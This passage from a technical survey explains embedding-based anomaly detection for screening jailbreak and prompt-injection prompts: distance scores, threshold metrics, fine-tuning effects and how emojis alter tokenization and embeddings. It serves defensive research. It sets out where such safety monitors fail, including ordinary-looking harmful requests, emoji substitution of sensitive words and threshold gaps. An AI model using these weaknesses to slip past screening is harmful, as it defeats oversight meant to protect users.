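# Embedding-based anomaly detection for adversarial text and its reliability on emoji-shifted inputs

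## What does embedding-based anomaly detection look for?

Embedding-based anomaly detection screens text without a list of forbidden content. A model converts each text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. A detector then measures how far that vector is from the vectors of ordinary texts and flags any text whose vector is unusually far away. The approach comes from the wider field of anomaly detection, which also covers card fraud and network intrusions. Researchers now apply it to prompts, the messages people send to a language model, to try to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse.

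Computers treat an emoji as a character like any other, and adding one to a sentence moves the sentence's embedding. People often add emojis to harmless messages, so a detector that treats distance as a warning sign might flag a message because of a smiley. It might also miss an emoji that changes what a sentence means. Which of these happens depends on what the distance measures.

### From a sentence to a vector

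Take a harmless request that Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, prints as a sample from Dolly, a public collection of instructions: "What is the difference between hardwood and softwood?" It is 53 characters long. A program called a tokenizer cuts the string into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "the" is usually one token, "softwood" may break into two, and the question mark gets its own, so the request comes to roughly ten tokens. (An emoji may take one token or several.)

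From there the path depends on the model. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025), in *EmbeddingGemma*, describe a small text encoder from Google, a model whose only job is to produce embeddings. The tokens pass through 24 layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention lets every token's vector depend on all the others, so that the vector for "difference" comes to reflect what the question compares. The last layer yields one vector of 768 numbers per token. The encoder then averages them, a step known as mean pooling:

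$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{h}_i$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the vector of token $i$. Two more linear maps expand $\mathbf{p}$ to 3,072 numbers and then reduce it back to 768, which gives the embedding. The embedding is the same size for a one-line question as for a long paragraph.

Distances between these vectors are meaningful only because of how Google trained the encoder. The training data pair each query with a passage that answers it, and the main training objective rewards the encoder for placing the two close together and other passages further away, regardless of whether any of the text is harmful. The encoder should therefore place the hardwood question near texts about timber.

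The other source of embeddings is a language model's internal state. Fomin feeds each prompt to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and takes the final-layer vector at the last token of the user's message. In such a model, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so an early token's vector cannot reflect the whole message. Averaging is possible here too, though *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) warns that it dilutes signals active in only a few tokens. Moving the reading point from the end of the user's message to the end of the chat template raised Fomin's accuracy from 43% to 65% on one set of harmful requests, but lowered it from 71% to 29% on a set of prompt attacks.

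A detector that uses a separate text encoder can screen input to any chatbot, while one that uses the chatbot's internal states requires access to the model's inner workings. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond AUROC* that internal states are worth studying because they may contain traces of malicious intent that survive a change of wording.

### Normality from examples alone

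Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. In symbols, if $p^{+}$ is the probability density of normal data, the anomalies are

$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^{+}(x) \le \tau\}$$

for some small threshold $\tau$. The definition is useful only if normal data crowd into a limited region, which Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption. The anomalies themselves can be anywhere.

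Nobody knows $p^{+}$ for chatbot prompts, so the detector approximates it with a reference set, a collection of ordinary texts whose embeddings define what the detector treats as normal. A detector fitted only on such texts, with no harmful examples, is called a one-class detector. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar et al., 2026) builds its detector on about 40,000 safe prompts from three public collections. One of these is Dolly, so the hardwood question is the kind of text this detector should accept.

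The detector's score still needs a threshold. A common method, which Tehabsim and colleagues describe, is to score a batch of benign prompts and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, say 5%, score above it. The false-alarm rate then stays at 5% as long as users write prompts like those in the batch.

### Two numbers for judging a detector

Suppose a detector scores ten texts, giving higher scores to more anomalous ones. The five benign texts get 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and the five harmful ones get 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10.

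AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random harmful text scores as more anomalous than a random benign one. The ten texts form 25 harmful–benign pairs. The harmful texts at 8, 9 and 10 score higher than every benign text, and those at 5 and 6 score higher than all but the benign text at 7. The harmful text therefore scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that harmful texts tend to look more normal than benign ones.

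FPR@95 is the share of benign texts flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful ones. With five harmful texts, the threshold must catch all five, since four would be only 80%. It therefore has to drop to 5, which also flags the benign text at 7. One in five benign texts is flagged, so FPR@95 is 20%.

If the harmful text that scored 5 scored 1.5 instead, AUROC would fall to 20 wins out of 25, or 0.80, which still looks respectable. FPR@95 would rise to 80%, because the threshold would have to drop to 1.5 and four of the five benign texts score above that. One well-hidden harmful text can therefore lower AUROC only slightly but make the detector useless at the threshold where someone would want to use it. The same thing happens with real data. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, report a one-class detector with an AUROC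 of 0.937 that catches only 46% of unsafe cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

### The alternative: learning from labelled attacks

Another approach is to train a classifier on embeddings of both attacks and benign prompts, rather than model only ordinary text. Ayub and Majumdar did this in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (October 2024), using 467,057 prompts, of which 109,934 were malicious. A prompt injection is a text that tries to override the instructions an application's developer gave the model. They used three text encoders, with vectors of 384, 1,024 and 1,536 numbers, and their best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.764. When they reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, they found no clear separation between malicious and benign prompts. In one of the three kinds of plot, the two axes kept only about a quarter of the variation, so a gap could still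 exist in the full space, but these attacks clearly do not form a distant group of their own.

Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, trained a similar classifier on 17,085 prompts, including 1,580 known jailbreaks. It scored 0.96 on JailbreakHub, a public test set, using F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts, it missed 81% of the jailbreaks. It probably did better on JailbreakHub because much of its training data came from the same team's collection.

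Fomin measured this effect with a classifier on internal states. Its AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when he held out each test dataset from training. Part of the higher score reflects the formatting and conventions of particular datasets. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) similarly reports that the more a jailbreak's strategy differs from those in the training data, the less likely the classifier is to catch it. Sometimes missed attacks result more from the threshold than from the ranking. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a recent embedding classifier, caught every prompt from two unfamiliar attack families at its default threshold but none of the 60 from a third. At a lower threshold, it caught all 60 without flagging any of 2,000 benign samples.

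One-class detection is meant to avoid this dependence on known attacks, but it can perform less well than a classifier trained with unsafe examples. Chen and colleagues compared both approaches on the same internal states, read at the end of the model's own response. On the five larger models they tested, the best one-class detectors reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.94, while a simple classifier trained with unsafe examples reached 0.97 to 0.99. The classifier's advantage holds for unsafe text similar to its training examples, and Chen and colleagues consider the lower performance of one-class detection a reasonable trade-off where new attacks keep appearing.

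### Unusual, out-of-distribution, adversarial, harmful

Embedding-based anomaly detection makes sense only if attacks look unusual. Ganguly and colleagues state the strongest form of this assumption, that adversarial prompts are "by definition" out-of-distribution because they must deviate from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This claim conflates properties that a text can have separately. A text is *unusual* if it is improbable given the reference set. It is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it was drawn from a different distribution than the reference set. It is *adversarial* if its purpose is to make a system misbehave, and *harmful* if what it asks for or might bring about is harmful. Distance in embedding space is at best a measure of how unusual a text is, and the other three properties have to be inferred.

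Ruff and colleagues use cats to illustrate the difference between unusual and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. If cats are normal, a LaPerm, a rare breed, is unusual but still a cat, while a dog comes from a different distribution. Yet a dog with the right fur can be closer to some cat, pixel by pixel, than many cats are to each other. The same distinction applies to text. In a collection of everyday questions, a question about LaPerms is unusual but in-distribution. A soup recipe request typed into a phone app may come from a different distribution than a curated reference set and still be almost impossible to tell from it by distance. This is called near-OOD.

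Much OOD text is neither adversarial nor harmful. In *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025), the reference set is machine-written text, so ordinary human writing counts as OOD. Adversarial text can also be harmless. Fomin's benchmark, for example, includes prompts from Gandalf, a game in which players try to talk a chatbot into giving up a password. A question about how to make poison at home is harmful but not adversarial, because it contains no trick.

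Harmful text that looks ordinary causes the most trouble for a one-class detector. One version of Ganguly and colleagues' detector has an AUROC of 0.96 on AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, but 0.58 on XSTest, a benchmark of short, plainly worded prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues note that many jailbreaks keep the harmful intent and change only wording and structure, so they need not contain strange strings of characters. It is therefore too strong to say that adversarial text is anomalous by definition. Ganguly and colleagues also count off-topic queries among the texts their detector should flag, which is defensible for a narrow customer-service bot but means that anomalous text may not be dangerous.

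In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) examined a simple one-class score, the similarity of a response to the average safe response, and proved that safe examples alone cannot determine whether unsafe responses will score lower or higher than safe ones. On two human-labelled datasets, with comparisons designed so that the prompt's topic could not reveal the label, the score's AUROC was between 0.457 and 0.545. The result covers only this score and has limited bearing on methods that model the spread of safe texts, but it shows that closeness to safe examples does not necessarily mean safety.

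### A change of meaning or a change of style

Texts can also differ from the reference set in their semantic features, which vary with the label a classifier has to predict, or in their background features, which do not. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) makes this distinction. Going from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift, because the words of praise stay the same while the words around them change. Going from news to tweets is also a background shift. A semantic shift happens when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers and its training data had no requests of that class.

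The distinction matters because detectors do not respond equally to both. Arora and colleagues tested perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, against a classifier's confidence in its own prediction. Perplexity separated film reviews from business reviews with an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.575 for confidence. On news topics absent from training, confidence scored higher, at 0.789 against 0.602. Both did badly when the only change was a short stock phrase at the end of a sentence (0.42 to 0.62). Neither method uses embedding distance, so these figures do not apply directly to embedding-based detectors, but they make it doubtful that a small addition is enough on its own to be detected.

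An emoji edit can cause either kind of shift. For a safety detector, the label is harmful or benign. Adding a smiley after the hardwood question changes neither the label nor the request, so it is a background shift. This is probably the common case, since 58% of emojis come at the end in one set of tweets that *Beyond a Single Sentiment Score* (2026) analyses. But an emoji that replaces a word can change what the text is about. *EMODIS* (2025), a test of how language models interpret emojis, includes a sentence in which someone posts a bomb emoji after an announcement. Depending on the context, the emoji means shocking news or an actual bomb. Arora and colleagues devised their categories for comparing whole datasets, so applying them to single emojis is an inference.

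Adversarial and harmless edits both cause an embedding shift, a change in the position of the text's vector, and the size of the shift is not enough to identify its cause. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lists both adversarial examples and style changes under covariate shift, meaning a change in the inputs rather than the classes. This category includes both a jailbreak that rewords a harmful request without changing its meaning and a friendly message with a smiley at the end, so sensitivity to covariate shift is not enough by itself to distinguish them.

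## How is an embedding turned into an anomaly score?

To score a text, a detector has to reduce the hundreds of numbers in its embedding to one. One-class detectors differ in the formula they use for this, but nearly all of them follow the same procedure:

1. Embed every text in the reference set, for example 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. Fit a description of those embeddings. It can be as small as their average or as large as the whole collection.
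3. Embed the new text with the same model and calculate how poorly it fits the description. The result is the anomaly score.
4. Flag the text if its score is above a threshold.

The threshold should come from benign texts not used in step 2, because a description fits the texts it was built from better than it fits new ones. In a nearest-neighbour detector, each reference text is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. With 1,000 held-out texts and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the developer sorts the scores and puts the threshold between the 950th and the 951st. The true rate will be close to 5%, with a standard error from sampling of about 0.7 percentage points, or 2.2 points with only 100 texts.

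Much of the evidence on these formulas comes from general research on OOD detection, where papers often report a miss rate instead of the false-alarm rate measured by FPR@95. They set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass, then report the share of OOD inputs that also pass.

### Measuring distance in units of spread

The simplest description of a reference set is its average embedding. The score is then the straight-line distance from that average:

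$$s_{\text{mean}}(\mathbf{z}) = \lVert \mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert, \qquad \boldsymbol{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{z}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the embedding of the new text and $\mathbf{z}_1,\dots,\mathbf{z}_n$ are the reference embeddings. The formula assumes that the reference embeddings have the same spread in every direction, but real embeddings vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A difference of a given length may be common in one direction and very rare in another, and straight-line distance gives both the same score.

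Mahalanobis distance measures each step against the reference set's own spread:

$$D(\mathbf{z})=\sqrt{(\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}(\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}$$

The covariance matrix $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The formula is easier to read in a form that Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, use. Rotate the axes until they line up with the reference set's principal components, the directions in which it varies without correlation. Then

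$$D(\mathbf{z})^2=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $y_i$ is how far the text lies from the mean along component $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the reference set along it.

Suppose a two-dimensional reference set has mean zero, with a variance of 4 along the horizontal axis and 0.04 along the vertical axis, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.2. A text displaced from the mean by 1 horizontally is half a standard deviation away, so it scores 1/2 = 0.5. A text displaced by 1 vertically scores 1/0.2 = 5. By straight-line distance, both would score 1.

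If the reference embeddings also follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to several dimensions, the squared distance $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions. *Beyond fine-tuning* (Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues, 2024) uses this distribution to convert distances into probabilities. In two dimensions, the share of ordinary texts beyond a distance $t$ is then $e^{-t^2/2}$, which equals 5% at $t=\sqrt{2\ln 20}\approx 2.45$. With this threshold, the detector flags the vertical displacement and passes the horizontal one.

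Correcting for covariance improves detection on real text. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, fitted a Gaussian to the internal states of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, using 1,000 ordinary English sentences, then scored pairs of sentences in which only one was acceptable English. The unacceptable sentence got the higher score in 83.0% of pairs with the full covariance matrix and in 75.2% with a single variance for all directions, which amounts to straight-line distance. The gap can be larger on toxic text, where Ganguly and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.733 for straight-line distance.

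### The same score as a likelihood

Mahalanobis distance also has a probabilistic meaning. The density of a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions is

$$p(\mathbf{z})=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}\,|\boldsymbol{\Sigma}|^{1/2}}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}D(\mathbf{z})^2\right)$$

and taking the negative logarithm gives

$$-\log p(\mathbf{z})=\tfrac{1}{2}D(\mathbf{z})^2+\tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi+\tfrac{1}{2}\log|\boldsymbol{\Sigma}|$$

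The last two terms are the same for every text, so the negative log-likelihood is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. Ranking texts by $D$, $D^2$ or negative log-likelihood gives the same order and the same AUROC, and only the threshold has to be converted. If the Gaussian is a fair model of ordinary text, a Mahalanobis threshold flags points of low density, which is the definition of an anomaly.

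In the two-dimensional example, the constant is about 0.92. The negative log-likelihood is 0.125 + 0.92 ≈ 1.05 for the horizontal displacement and 12.5 + 0.92 ≈ 13.4 for the vertical one, so the density is about 240,000 times lower at the vertical point.

However, a shift that is obvious in two dimensions can be hidden by ordinary variation in hundreds of others. The squared distance of an ordinary text from the mean averages $d$, so in 768 dimensions a typical text is already about 27.7 units away, and the 95% threshold is about 28.9. Nearly all ordinary texts lie in a thin shell around the mean, a pattern that Ganguly and colleagues confirmed on 10,000 safe prompts. If a typical text moves by the step that scored 5 on its own, its squared distance rises on average from about 768 to 793, still well below the squared threshold of about 834.

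### Where a single Gaussian fails

The Gaussian assumption can fail in ways that distort the score. Mahalanobis distance works well on some image classifiers and badly on others, and in *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced much of the difference to the lengths of the embedding vectors. If the vectors of a class were Gaussian, their lengths would barely vary. In one strong classifier they varied widely, and images with short vectors were scored as normal regardless of what they showed. The miss rate on a set of unfamiliar images was 58.2% for this classifier, against 31.3% for a similar one whose vector lengths were roughly as expected. Scaling every embedding to length 1 before fitting the mean and covariance consistently improved detection across 44 models.

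A single Gaussian also assumes that the embeddings form one cluster, but *Rainproof* (2022) shows that the internal states of text generators form several. If a reference set is half recipes and half programming questions, the mean falls between the two clusters, and a text that resembles neither could get the lowest anomaly score. Classifiers avoid this by fitting one mean per class, but benign prompts usually have no class labels.

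Salimbeni and colleagues tested near-OOD texts. They fine-tuned Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, on medical exam questions, then tried to separate those questions from anatomy and clinical knowledge questions in a different benchmark. Mahalanobis distance on last-layer embeddings had AUROCs of 0.312 and 0.428, both worse than chance.

A variant that does better here is the relative Mahalanobis distance, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) adapts to language models:

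$$D_{\text{rel}}(\mathbf{z}) = D_{\text{ref}}(\mathbf{z})^2 - D_{\text{bg}}(\mathbf{z})^2$$

The second term is the squared distance to a background collection of texts. Features that make a text unusual for both collections largely cancel out, so the score mainly reflects what is unusual for the reference set. In Salimbeni and colleagues' test, using this term raised the AUROCs to 0.730 and 0.688. But it requires a second dataset, and the result depends heavily on which one the developer picks.

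### Estimating the covariance in hundreds of dimensions

Even if ordinary embeddings were Gaussian, the detector would have to estimate $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ from a finite reference set. In 768 dimensions, the matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. With 500 reference texts, the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 269 directions, so the matrix has no inverse and the formula cannot be evaluated.

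With more texts than dimensions, none of the estimated variances is zero, but sampling error still makes the smallest too small and the largest too large. If the true variance were 1 in each of 768 directions, estimates from 2,000 Gaussian reference texts would range from about 0.14 to 2.6. With 40,000 texts, the range would narrow to about 0.74 to 1.3. Mahalanobis distance divides by these estimates, so a direction whose variance is estimated at a seventh of its true value gets seven times the weight it should. A threshold set on held-out texts still keeps the false-alarm rate correct, since their scores are inflated as well, but detection gets worse because noise from badly estimated directions obscures real differences.

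The directions with little variance can be the most informative ones, so discarding them to fix this problem can make detection worse. Podolskiy and colleagues trained RoBERTa to recognise 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant. After training, ordinary requests varied mostly along about 150 components, and unfamiliar requests stood out in the remaining ones, where ordinary requests barely varied.

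Shrinkage is a compromise. It blends the estimated matrix with a round one that has the same average variance:

$$\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{\alpha}=(1-\alpha)\,\hat{\boldsymbol{\Sigma}}+\alpha\,\bar{\lambda}\,\mathbf{I}$$

Here $\hat{\boldsymbol{\Sigma}}$ is the covariance estimate, $\bar{\lambda}$ is the average of its variances, $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=0$ the score is ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and at $\alpha=1$ it ranks texts by straight-line distance from the mean. Intermediate values of $\alpha$ raise small variances and lower large ones, so no direction has a variance near zero and the inverse is stable.

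This adjustment also makes the detector less sensitive in those narrow directions. In the two-dimensional example, the average variance is 2.02. With $\alpha=0.01$, the vertical variance rises from 0.04 to about 0.06 and the vertical displacement scores 4.1 instead of 5, so the detector still flags it. With $\alpha=0.2$, the variance rises to 0.44 and the score falls to 1.5, which is below the recalculated threshold of about 2.1, so the detector lets the text pass. Standard software can estimate $\alpha$ from the reference set, but it aims for an accurate covariance matrix, which may not be the one that catches the most harmful text.

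A cruder option keeps only the variance of each coordinate and ignores all correlations, which leaves 768 variances to estimate. In Li's test, it got 75.5% of pairs correct and lost nearly all of the full matrix's advantage.

### Nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour distance needs neither a mean nor a covariance matrix. The detector stores all the reference embeddings, sorts them by distance from the new text and takes the distance to the $k$-th:

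$$s_{k\text{NN}}(\mathbf{z})=\lVert \mathbf{z}-\mathbf{z}_{(k)}\rVert$$

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, argued for the nearest-neighbour score after finding that an image classifier's embeddings failed a standard test for Gaussian shape. They scaled all embeddings to length 1, which makes ranking by straight-line distance the same as ranking by the angle between vectors. On one classifier, the nearest-neighbour score had an average miss rate of 29.2% over five test sets, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance. The miss rate for Mahalanobis distance also varied much more across test sets, from 6.0% on one to 83.5% on another, while the nearest-neighbour score stayed between 18.5% and 47.8%.

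The score does assume that an ordinary text has at least $k$ close neighbours in the reference set. If $k$ is 50 and the reference set contains thousands of coding questions but only 30 about beekeeping, the fiftieth neighbour of a new beekeeping question will be about something else, and the detector may flag a harmless question because its topic is rare. A smaller $k$ avoids this but makes the score depend on a few texts, so one harmful prompt included in the reference set by mistake could make similar prompts look normal. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for one dataset and 200 for another.

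The method also does not solve the near-OOD problem. With last-layer embeddings, it did slightly worse than Mahalanobis distance on the anatomy and clinical questions (AUROCs of 0.296 and 0.387). Speed is unlikely to be a major obstacle, since approximate search takes milliseconds even in a database of billions of items.

### Mixtures, boundaries and reconstructions

A Gaussian mixture can describe several clusters without class labels. It models the reference set as a weighted sum of Gaussians and uses the negative log-likelihood as the score:

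$$s_{\text{GMM}}(\mathbf{z})=-\log\sum_{m=1}^{M}\pi_m\,\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{z};\boldsymbol{\mu}_m,\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_m)$$

The weights $\pi_m$ add up to 1, and each component has its own mean and covariance matrix. The assumption is now that ordinary text falls into $M$ roughly elliptical groups. Using more components makes estimation harder. Eight components in 768 dimensions have about 2.4 million distinct covariance entries, and each component is fitted to only its share of the reference texts. A component may also collapse onto a handful of near-identical texts, where its variance approaches zero and its density grows without limit.

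In Li's sentence test, accuracy rose from 83.0% with one Gaussian to 84.9% with eight, then fell to 82.7% with sixteen. Li judged the gain too small to justify the longer training. Müller and Hein note that attempts to add mixtures to existing image classifiers at large scale have so far not succeeded.

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the reference set instead of estimating a density. With the usual choice of similarity function, its score is

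$$s_{\text{SVM}}(\mathbf{z})=\rho-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i\exp\!\left(-\gamma\lVert \mathbf{z}-\mathbf{z}_i\rVert^2\right)$$

Each reference text raises the similarity of any text close to it. Training sets the offset $\rho$ and the weights $\beta_i$, most of which end up at zero. The score is positive outside the boundary, and a parameter $\nu$ caps the share of reference texts that can fall there.

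The one-class SVM's weak point is $\gamma$, which determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. If $\gamma$ is too large, the boundary fits so tightly around each reference text that almost any new text counts as an anomaly, and if it is too small, the boundary includes nearly everything. Without harmful examples, a developer has no direct way to tell which value will detect harmful text best. In Li's comparison, the best one-class SVM got 73.8% of pairs right, less than even the straight-line version of the Gaussian. He used the software's default settings, though, so tuning might have narrowed the gap.

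Autoencoders take a different route. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input to a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from it. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, examine the usual score, the mean squared reconstruction error:

$$s_{\text{AE}}(\mathbf{z})=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(z_j-\hat{z}_j)^2,\qquad \hat{\mathbf{z}}=h(g(\mathbf{z}))$$

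where $g$ is the encoder and $h$ the decoder. The assumption is that a network trained only on ordinary data will rebuild anomalies badly.

Bouman and Heskes prove that reconstruction error can fail completely as an anomaly score. A linear autoencoder learns to project its input onto the flat surface through the data spanned by the leading principal components. Any point on that surface comes back unchanged, and the surface extends forever, so some points arbitrarily far from the training data have a reconstruction error of zero. In the two-dimensional example, an autoencoder with a one-number code would keep the horizontal coordinate and set the vertical one to zero. The text displaced by 1 vertically would have an error of 0.5. A text displaced by 1,000 horizontally would have an error of zero, although its Mahalanobis distance is 500.

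The proof applies to any vectors, including text embeddings. For non-linear autoencoders, the kind people use in practice, Bouman and Heskes prove the same failure only for a simple case, and their other evidence comes from experiments on tabular and image data. How often this failure occurs with real text is an open question.

### Does fine-tuning the encoder help?

Most of these scores were in use before today's language models, and researchers have disagreed about which embeddings to use with them. The modern use of Mahalanobis distance goes back to Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Using a trained image classifier, they calculated a mean embedding for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then scored each image by its distance to the nearest mean. In one test, their full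 method, which also combined several layers of the network, caught 90.9% of out-of-distribution images while passing 95% of ordinary ones, compared with 45.6% caught by the best earlier method.

Podolskiy and colleagues applied the method to text three years later, to detect requests that a digital assistant cannot handle. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa, meaning they trained it further on labelled requests of the supported kinds. On the dataset with 150 kinds of request, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.971 for the classifier's own confidence. They concluded that fine-tuning was crucial, because it pulls supported requests into dense clusters.

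Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, found the opposite. With newsgroup posts as the reference set and sentence pairs from a test of logical inference as the anomalies, Mahalanobis distance had a miss rate of 0% on the original RoBERTa and 24.8% on the best fine-tuned version. Their explanation is that the original model places each kind of text in its own cluster, whereas fine-tuning splits the reference cluster by class and lets foreign texts fall in the gaps. But fine-tuning did better when the reference set and the anomalies were both news items and differed only in category, with an AUROC of 0.877 compared with 0.550 for the original model.

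The two sides were measuring different shifts, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, showed by testing both on the same footing:

| Score | Embeddings | AUROC, background shift | AUROC, semantic shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | original | 0.933 | 0.742 |
| Mahalanobis distance | fine-tuned | 0.723 | 0.885 |
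| k-nearest neighbours | original | 0.927 | 0.787 |
| k-nearest neighbours | fine-tuned | 0.726 | 0.895 |

Fine-tuning trains a model to keep the information that separates the classes and lose the rest. In one test, the reference set was short film reviews, averaging 19 tokens, and the anomalies were long ones, averaging 230, so length alone would separate them. As fine-tuning went on, the embeddings gradually lost information about sentence length, and detection worsened. Adding the distances from the embeddings before and after fine-tuning gave a more consistent detector, with an average miss rate about 8 percentage points below the previous best.

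Another way to benefit from fine-tuning is to take the embedding from the part of the model that fine-tuning changes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices beside them. When Salimbeni and colleagues took embeddings from those matrices instead of the last layer, the AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.312 to 0.733 on anatomy questions and from 0.428 to 0.814 on clinical ones.

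The scores are still in use, although RoBERTa and the image classifiers of 2018 are now outdated. One-class safety detectors in 2026 generally take embeddings from a general-purpose text encoder or a chat model's internal states, without fine-tuning on the reference set. The 2023 results suggest that such embeddings should be better for detecting a change of style or genre than a new intention in familiar wording, though nobody in this dispute tested harmful prompts against benign ones.

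Current detectors also combine the older scores. Ganguly and colleagues scale the embeddings from three encoders to length 1, calculate four neighbourhood measures per encoder, and fit a Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM to the resulting twelve numbers. A covariance matrix for twelve numbers has only 78 distinct entries, so it is much easier to estimate than one for the full embeddings. Other detectors drop the one-class restriction and use a contrastive score, which also accounts for the distance to known harmful texts.

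## What does an emoji do to the embedding of a text?

All of these scores are computed from an embedding, and an emoji can affect every step of producing it. The emoji adds tokens to the text, and those tokens change the vectors of the surrounding words through attention before pooling. The size of the shift in the embedding depends on the emoji, its position in the text and the encoder.

### From a picture to tokens

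A computer stores an emoji as one or more code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. The smiling face with sunglasses is a single code point, U+1F60E. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Emoji* (2025) also defines sequences of code points that appear as one picture. A thumbs-up with a skin tone consists of two code points, one for the hand and one for the tone. A male health worker consists of four: a man, an invisible joiner, a medical symbol and an invisible character that selects the colour version. Emoticons such as :-) are ordinary characters arranged to look like a face, not emojis.

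UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, writes each code point as one to four bytes. The face with sunglasses takes four bytes and the health worker takes 13. Most current language models tokenize these bytes with byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes. The vocabulary starts as single bytes. An algorithm then repeatedly finds the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text and merges it into a new token. Common words end up as one token, but most emojis are too rare for all their bytes to merge.

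Cui, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *When 😊 Turns Hostile*, ran 1,393 single-character emojis through the tokenizers of several models. The GPT-4o and Llama 3 tokenizers split over 97% of the emojis into several tokens. Llama 3, for example, splits the microbe emoji into three tokens, one for the first two bytes, which most emojis share, and one for each of the other two. It splits the word "Microbe" into "micro" and "be", so the emoji and the word share no tokens.

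Skin tones add more tokens. In *Digital Skin, Digital Bias*, Li, Meka and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens in 2,735 skin-toned emojis and found an average of 4.0 in Gemma 2, 6.0 in Qwen 2 and 10.1 in Llama 3.2. In Llama 3.2, one such emoji can use as many tokens as the whole hardwood question. Mistral's tokenizer uses two tokens for each of four skin tones and five for the darkest, so the same gesture makes up a larger share of a message's tokens in the darkest tone.

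Some older encoders cannot represent emojis. BERT, a 2018 Google model on which many text encoders build, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, none of which are emojis by Li and colleagues' count. Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, found that a similar model, ELECTRA-small, replaces emojis with a generic "unknown" token. If an encoder does this to both a bomb emoji and a birthday cake emoji, the two produce the same embedding, so no distance formula can tell them apart.

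Byte-level tokenizers avoid this problem even for emojis that are newer than the model. Unicode 18.0, released in September 2026, added nine emoji characters, including a lighthouse (*Announcing the Unicode Standard, Version 18.0*). An older model can split the lighthouse into bytes like any other emoji, but it has had little chance to learn what those bytes mean together.

A model can still understand an emoji that its tokenizer splits into several tokens. According to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026), the single-byte tokens that stand in for uncommon characters make up about 0.2% of tokens in Qwen3.8, yet each occurs 10 to 100 million times per trillion training tokens. The fragments are therefore familiar, but models differ in how well they combine them. Cui and colleagues replaced the sensitive words in 100 harmful requests with emojis and asked four models whether the emojis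 conveyed harmful intent. GPT-4o recognised it in 87% of cases and Llama-3-8B in 41%.

### From tokens to one vector

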